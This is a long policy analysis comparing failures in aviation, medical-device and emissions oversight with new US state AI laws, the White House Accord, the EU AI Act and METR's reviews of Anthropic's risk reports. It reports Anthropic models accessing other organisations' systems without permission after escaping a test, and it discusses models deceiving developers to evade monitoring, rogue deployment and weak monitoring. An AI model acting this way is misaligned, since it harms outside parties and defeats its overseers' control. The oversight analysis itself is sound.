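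On 28 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail controls. The plane landed safely, but the captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

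The FAA sent airlines a warning and a procedure, and let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Some commentators blamed the airlines and their crews. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Better crews might have saved one or both flights, as a third pilot did on an earlier Lion Air flight, but a design that depends on such luck is still unsafe.

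The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and individual FAA staff had only part of the information. The watchdog also found that Boeing's structure did not give enough independence to the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further, accusing the FAA of having been captured by Boeing in a report written by Democratic staff. The report's central point does not depend on politics, since an aircraft model that complied with the rules crashed twice in five months.

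In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

### The door plug, and the return of delegated powers

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they gave a high reading. The retesting caused a dispute because the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

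In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems to the FAA, gave the FAA a say in who could serve as a manufacturer's delegated employee, and banned companies from pressuring those employees. These reforms concerned design, but on 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX at about 15,000 feet because of a manufacturing failure. All 177 people aboard survived, eight with minor injuries.

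The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug to repair rivets and closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the work, so inspectors did not know to check it. In its 2025 report, the board blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers, and also faulted the FAA for missing repeated, similar lapses in the factory's records of removed parts. The watchdog had written in 2021 that it was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated programme. The door plug failure arose in a different part of the business, but it supported the broader doubt about the FAA's oversight.

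The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month and putting more of its inspectors in Boeing's factories. In 2019 it had already stopped Boeing's staff from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting them issue certificates again in alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Alternating weeks is a sensible way to restore delegation gradually, because FAA inspectors can compare the aircraft they certify with those Boeing certifies. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request, after the company agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

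By June 2026 the FAA had yet to complete two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made after the 737 MAX crashes. One was to update the rule on how manufacturers certify changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. Boeing had used that rule to add MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes, to a design from the 1960s.

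### PIP: an audit that never tested the implants

The FAA itself had to approve the MAX, but European governments leave most checks of medical devices to private certifiers called notified bodies, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. European rules at the time required TÜV to assess PIP's design documents and its quality system (its procedures for buying materials and for making and testing implants), and to audit the factory periodically. The rules allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not clearly require either.

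TÜV visited eight times in about ten years and announced every visit. Its auditors found orderly documents that described implants filled with approved medical silicone. PIP actually filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Before each visit, staff hid the drums of industrial silicone and the records that mentioned them. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, later told police that the advance notice had made this easy.

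TÜV never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records. The records might have been enough to expose the fraud. PIP filled most of its implants with something else, so an auditor could have compared its purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold and seen that it bought far too little.

Government inspectors eventually did better. An inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration visited PIP in 2000 and found many manufacturing faults, but the visit concerned the company's salt-water implants for the American market and did not uncover the industrial silicone gel. French surgeons later reported that too many PIP implants were rupturing. In March 2010 French officials inspected the factory, found evidence of the gel and stopped sales.

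By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants. An expert group set up by the British government estimated in 2012 that 15% to 30% of them would rupture within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% for other brands. It found no evidence that the gel caused long-term illness, but many women had operations to remove their implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

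### Who pays when a certifier misses a fraud

PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV. TÜV replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to audit a quality system, not to test products or look for crimes.

A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, took this argument as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017 the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that if they had evidence a device might break the rules, they had to take every necessary step to find out. The court left the question of damages for patients to each country's law. Schmitt lost in Germany that year. In 2020, however, Germany's highest civil court accepted in a different case that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

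A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent and had to compensate victims.

These rulings matter because an auditor paid by the company it audits has little reason to be strict unless someone rechecks its work and penalizes carelessness. No one was rechecking TÜV's audits, and for years after the fraud came to light it was unclear whether a careless certifier would face any penalty. Liability to patients can partly make up for this, but it applies only after patients have been hurt.

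The European Commission told certifiers in 2013 to make a surprise visit at least once every three years. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, made surprise visits compulsory but lowered the minimum to one every five years. Certifiers must test a sample of devices on these visits. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. This requirement is aimed at PIP's method. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the certifier, unlike in the Gujarat experiment.

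The change has been slow because there were too few approved certifiers to re-examine every device. The EU is letting many devices stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation to reduce the burden on manufacturers.

### Volkswagen: cars that recognised the test

A surprise visit and a product test would have caught PIP, but neither would have caught Volkswagen, because its diesel cars were actually tested and passed. American and European rules limited cars' emissions of nitrogen oxide, a gas that damages the lungs. Laboratories measured these emissions by running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequence has to be standard so that results are comparable, and public so that manufacturers can design for it.

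Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested from readings such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised a test and turned them down on the road, which let Volkswagen avoid some difficult compromises between emissions, fuel use and equipment cost.

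Regulators had seen this trick before. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that let engines pass laboratory tests while polluting more on the highway. Part of the remedy was to test trucks on the road, and engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment to do it. The EPA then used such equipment mainly on trucks and continued to judge cars by laboratory tests. By 2011 the European Commission's own researchers had found that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than the limits allowed, but officials mostly attributed this to an unrealistic test and did not look for cheating.

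The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, suspected nothing either. It paid the West Virginia team for tests that it hoped would show European regulators that diesels could meet strict American limits. The team put their equipment in three cars and drove them around California. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxide per mile. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The same two Volkswagens passed when they were tested in a California government laboratory.

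The group's road-test results, published in May 2014, exposed the discrepancy in emissions. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators finally forced Volkswagen to confess in September 2015 by making clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

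Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from those sold in the United States through 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths. A later study by some of the same researchers estimated that the cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Both figures come from models, because nobody can identify the people who died. Volkswagen has paid more than $30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud.

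The EPA told manufacturers within days of announcing the scandal that it would add tests they could not predict. Since 2017 the EU has required road tests with portable equipment before it approves new types of car, and since 2020 national authorities have had to check a minimum number of cars already on sale. The Commission can test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Euro 7, the EU's next set of limits, covers a wider range of driving conditions and was due to apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026.

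A manufacturer could still program a car to recognise a road test, for example from the way the tester drives. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars are harder to cheat, because nothing in the car changes when it passes one.

### Four causes that need different remedies

More inspection would not have prevented all of these failures. Davis-Besse already had inspectors on site every working day. They needed to understand what rust on a filter meant and to have a reason to look harder at a plant with a good reputation. GAO doubted that even a full staff of inspectors would have followed up on the signs.

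The main weakness in the MAX's certification was delegation. Boeing's own employees made many of the judgments, and the FAA never saw the complete final design. An expert FAA engineer could have questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, but only after learning what MCAS could do. PIP's certifier audited the factory's procedures but not the product, so greater expertise in quality systems would only have helped it study false documents more closely. Volkswagen's regulators measured the right thing, but the cars behaved differently during the tests.

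A reform that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others. The surprise visits that Europe introduced after PIP would not expose a car that can detect a test. The American law passed after the MAX crashes made Boeing disclose more about its designs, but it did not prevent factory workers from leaving out four bolts.

In all four cases, the company or some of its employees gave false or incomplete information to the people checking it. That does not mean every failure began as a fraud. Nobody at Davis-Besse seems to have known about the hole, and Boeing's engineers did not expect MCAS to bring down an aircraft. But inspectors work mostly from what companies tell them, and the NRC used this fact to defend itself to GAO. GAO answered that the agency should not rely too heavily on a company's legal duty to be truthful.

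In each case, physical evidence that the company had not prepared for an inspector finally exposed the problem: a tube that tipped over, two crashes, ruptured implants, and exhaust measured on an ordinary road. Only the Volkswagen exhaust evidence came from a deliberate measurement. Regulators could arrange more such measurements, like the satellite study of air pollution on unmonitored days. They are most useful where a company controls nearly all the other evidence.

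### The failures that never happened

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often inspection works. Suppose 1,000 factories each develop one dangerous fault. If inspectors catch 95%, 50 faults remain to cause accidents. If they catch only half, 500 remain. In either case, every accident investigated will involve a fault that inspectors missed.

Successful inspections leave much less of a record than failed ones, because no committee investigates a crack that an operator found and repaired. The Davis-Besse story includes two such successes, both little known outside the industry. Operators inspecting the Oconee plant in South Carolina found the dangerous cracks that led the NRC to order wider checks in 2001, and a required inspection at Davis-Besse in 2010 found new cracks before they could do serious damage.

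The warnings at Davis-Besse, like those before the Potomac collision, also look clearer in hindsight. FirstEnergy's staff wrote several thousand reports a year about conditions that needed attention, and an inspector who followed up every sign like the acid and rust would have spent most of the time on harmless ones. That is a fair defence of the individual inspectors, but a weaker one of the NRC, which had known about this type of corrosion for more than 20 years and had not made sure its inspectors knew about it.

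## What laws and agreements now require of AI developers

American states have begun to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, mainly by making them publish how they manage severe risks. The laws require things an outsider can check, such as a published document, a report within 72 hours or an auditor's signature. None of the laws defines a safe model, so a company could supply all of these things and still release a dangerous one.

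Three US states have passed laws regulating frontier developers, companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A regulator can check both numbers without judging how dangerous a model is. This makes the laws easy to apply, but they could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

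Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects the framework must address. For instance, the developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The state does not prescribe the answers, an approach known as management-based regulation, which is also used in food safety.

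The Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

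### How the three state laws compare

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Documents to publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a redacted audit report with a summary |
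| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act itself | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York also requires a covered model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people. Those figures probably predate New York's amendments to the Act, because *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois thresholds as closely tracking the amended version. New York's bill had an audit clause too, but lawmakers dropped it. The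 law firm Cooley confirms that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

Illinois's incident-reporting law will produce few reports of near misses. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or gets hurt as a result. An incident that causes no harm must be reported only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. Illinois would probably have required reports of these cases only if they had caused injuries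 or enormous damage.

Reports to Illinois's emergency management agency are also exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the agency will publish only anonymised totals, starting by January 2029. Unlike NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, the Act does not protect a developer that reports an honest mistake from punishment.

An employee may know about a problem that the company has not reported. Illinois bars developers from punishing safety staff who tell the state, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the complaints to directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. Other employees would have to rely on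 the state's general whistleblower law.

### The annual audit in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor once a year. No other state requires this, although New York City already requires audits of hiring software. The Illinois audit clause refers only to its own section, which covers the safety framework, reports on new models and summaries of risk from internal use. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time or protected whistleblowers. Levi and colleagues and Cooley both describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the Act. A separate clause, on federal rules that developers may follow instead, seems to imply that audits will include incident reporting, so a court may have to settle the point.

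The auditor mostly compares the developer's conduct with a document the developer wrote. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test whether each new model helps people make biological weapons, and will hold back any model that lets more than 20% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test and whether the developer held back a model that scored 25%. But the auditor cannot fail the developer for setting the limit at 20% when it should have been 5%. The developer could even raise the limit to 30%, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

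One rule in the section could require more of an auditor. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. To check compliance properly, an auditor would need evidence about the model itself to determine whether the company's public account of it is true. The Act entitles the auditor to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, but does not specify whether the auditor may test the model. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. An auditor who only reads documents could miss false statements, as TÜV Rheinland did when it audited the breast implant maker PIP.

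The rules on independence are better than those TÜV worked under, but they leave the main conflict of interest in place. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois has adopted none of the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The Act provides for no backchecks, and its fines apply only to developers, so a careless auditor faces few consequences unless somebody sues under another law. California may eventually give auditors more reason to be careful, because it enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according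 to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from that copy. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no clear right to see the rest, so an official who suspected that a company had removed something because it was embarrassing might have to go to court to see it.

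The law firm Cooley warns developers that an audit report could show regulators where to look and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. That risk gives companies a reason to fix problems before the audit, which is presumably what lawmakers want, but it also gives them a reason not to put their doubts in writing.

The fines alone are too small to change much. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked filing cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. At that rate, it takes in $3 million in less than six hours. Even a developer certain of getting caught would save money by breaking a rule if obeying it cost more than the fine, and delaying a major model could easily cost more than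 $3 million. Most of the deterrence would have to come from bad publicity, lawsuits and nervous investors.

The Act makes a developer's promises legally binding, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. But developers can reduce this risk by promising less in their frameworks.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration opposed state laws of this kind and preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Its text fits on one page, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It describes four layers of control:

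- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

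Banks and listed companies already use much the same arrangement, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. But the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no standard for the auditors to apply.

It had no dates either until 3 December, when officials met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene its board committee to review compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December auditor deadline by signing a contract.

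The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading the company's reports to testing its models.

### The argument over self-policing

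Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation (Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). He also promised not to stifle a technology he believes the United States leads in. In IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield*, Vice President JD Vance doubted the value of an AI version of the FAA, because most officials know much less about the technology than the people building it. He also thought governments regulate badly in a panic. He wanted companies to remain liable for harm under ordinary product law, and existing agencies to step in when products injure or mislead people.

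Vance is right that officials know less than developers, and an AI regulator could easily end up in the position the FAA was in with the 737 MAX. But NRC inspectors oversee reactors without understanding every part. A shortage of expertise is a reason to hire experts and write rules carefully, and the boards and outside auditors on whom the Accord relies face the same shortage.

Liability is a weak substitute for inspection when the possible harm is very large, because compensation comes only after the harm and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

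Critics mostly complained that nobody could enforce the Accord. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US Treasury, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that such agreements have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and he argued that nobody can be caught breaking a promise worded that way. This is slightly harsh, because the text ends by saying that the companies are committed to the controls, and the December deadlines are easy to verify. His stronger objection is that a company that moves money and computing power from capability to safety may lose ground to its rivals, and the Accord does nothing to change that.

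Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes other critics, including the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who said that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly argues that it lets them define the scope of their oversight. The Illinois law has the same weakness because developers write their own frameworks, but Illinois can at least fine a company that ignores its framework.

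In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, the journalist David Sanger (2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. He notes that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and that Boeing cannot certify its own planes. The FAA does delegate much of the certification work to Boeing's staff, but it can revoke that permission, and the Accord gives no agency a similar power over AI developers. Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, but the Accord's published wording mentions only an external auditor or evaluator.

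Some signatories have asked for more than the Accord contains. Two weeks before the Accord, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for laws requiring third-party audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. For now, the companies have promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. That promise is in tension with Vance's warning against a cartel of the largest developers, and the companies already face antitrust suits alleging that they coordinated to slow development.

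### The European Union's power to examine a model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. A notified body, an outside certifier like the one PIP deceived, is needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices.

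The Act as passed applied most of its rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

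The Commission can demand documents and information from these developers. If that is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a software connection or to the source code. This power is the closest any of these rules comes to having an inspector test the equipment, and none of the three American laws gives officials a comparable one. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $4.6 billion, 3% would be $138 million, 46 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

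The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began.

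## What audits and disclosures of AI have found so far

Illinois's audits have not begun and the European Commission's power to examine models is only months old, so the evidence on auditing AI comes from a New York City law on hiring software, a few reviews that developers invited, and what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. Nobody has yet measured whether these audits and disclosures make AI safer. There is more evidence on how much auditors get to see and who decides what they check.

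### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to post an independent bias audit every year and to tell applicants about the software, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If the software selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is

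30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking that law.

To measure compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

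Nobody knows how many of the other 373 employers broke the law, so compliance may not be as bad as those numbers make it look. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. Roughly, the software's score has to be the only factor in a decision, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to each CV can decide that the score is just one factor among several, and then it doesn't have to do an audit or explain why it didn't.

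Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. Suppose that 100 employers have posted no audit. Perhaps 50 use no such software, 35 use it but have concluded that the law does not cover them, and 15 are ignoring the law. An outsider who visits their websites cannot tell these groups apart.

Grossman's argument that buyers will assume the worst of a silent seller does not hold here, because applicants have no reason to think badly of an employer that publishes no audit if most such employers may have nothing to audit. An employer that commissions an audit and dislikes the result can also reconsider whether the law covers it. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Either the software was mostly fair or employers with worse results did not publish them, and 18 audits are too few to tell which.

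The city's own enforcers did little better than the students. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The 17 violations are only potential because the comptroller's staff could not see how the employers made their decisions either. Still, the law's vague definition can hardly explain the whole difference between the two counts.

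DiNapoli's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), adds that the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. These were the employers it most needed to find, but complaints could not reliably identify them because applicants often did not know that software had screened them. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

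Existing audits vary in what they check. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor, or a future standards body, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses the choice. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the range of demographic groups among the problems they met when collecting audits done under the law. They have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for a company that sells auditing software. Even so, an employer that pays for its own audit can look for an auditor likely to give a favorable result.

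State laws on frontier models define more clearly which companies they cover, but they share the problem of loose standards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done much of the outside reviewing of the most powerful models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, although they give it access to their models and free usage. This removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. But METR still works by invitation, so a company that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

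METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot that METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) operate inside a company without its permission. METR's longest series of reviews covers reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR checks whether that argument is sound.

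Auditors' access has varied a lot. In a pilot on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. For a later review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw passages that Anthropic had left out of the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

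In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

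METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

### The October 2026 review

METR's next review dealt with misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. It covered one section of the 186-page risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. The report also covers chemical and biological weapons and automated research.

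The reviewers had much less information this time. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

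METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. It based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. An argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do great damage has to be made again for every more capable model. METR published its review on 20 October, when the assessment of the July models was already three months old.

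The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The second point is more serious, because a finding of low risk means little if the same methods would have produced it even if the risk were higher.

Suppose that, before reading the report, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's method finds "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If it would also find "low risk" 80% of the time when the risk is high, the outsider's estimate after a reassuring report should be

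(10% × 80%) ÷ (10% × 80% + 90% × 95%) ≈ 8.6%

so the report has barely changed anything. If the method missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report would bring the estimate down to about 1.2%. These figures are invented, and METR did not put numbers on its doubts in this way. But they show how somebody can agree that the risk is probably low and still consider the report inadequate.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help somebody exploit those gaps. But people who read only the public report got too favourable a picture and couldn't have known this until METR told them. State officials in Illinois could face the same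 problem, because the law there gives them the redacted copy of each audit.

### More access, and more redaction

METR got far more access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. Over about 11 weeks, it analysed internal data and interviewed staff, and it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

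Here the extra access led to a real disagreement about whether a company had met one of its own standards, which is the kind of disagreement an auditor is meant to raise. But the company also sets the standard and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes since the previous report.

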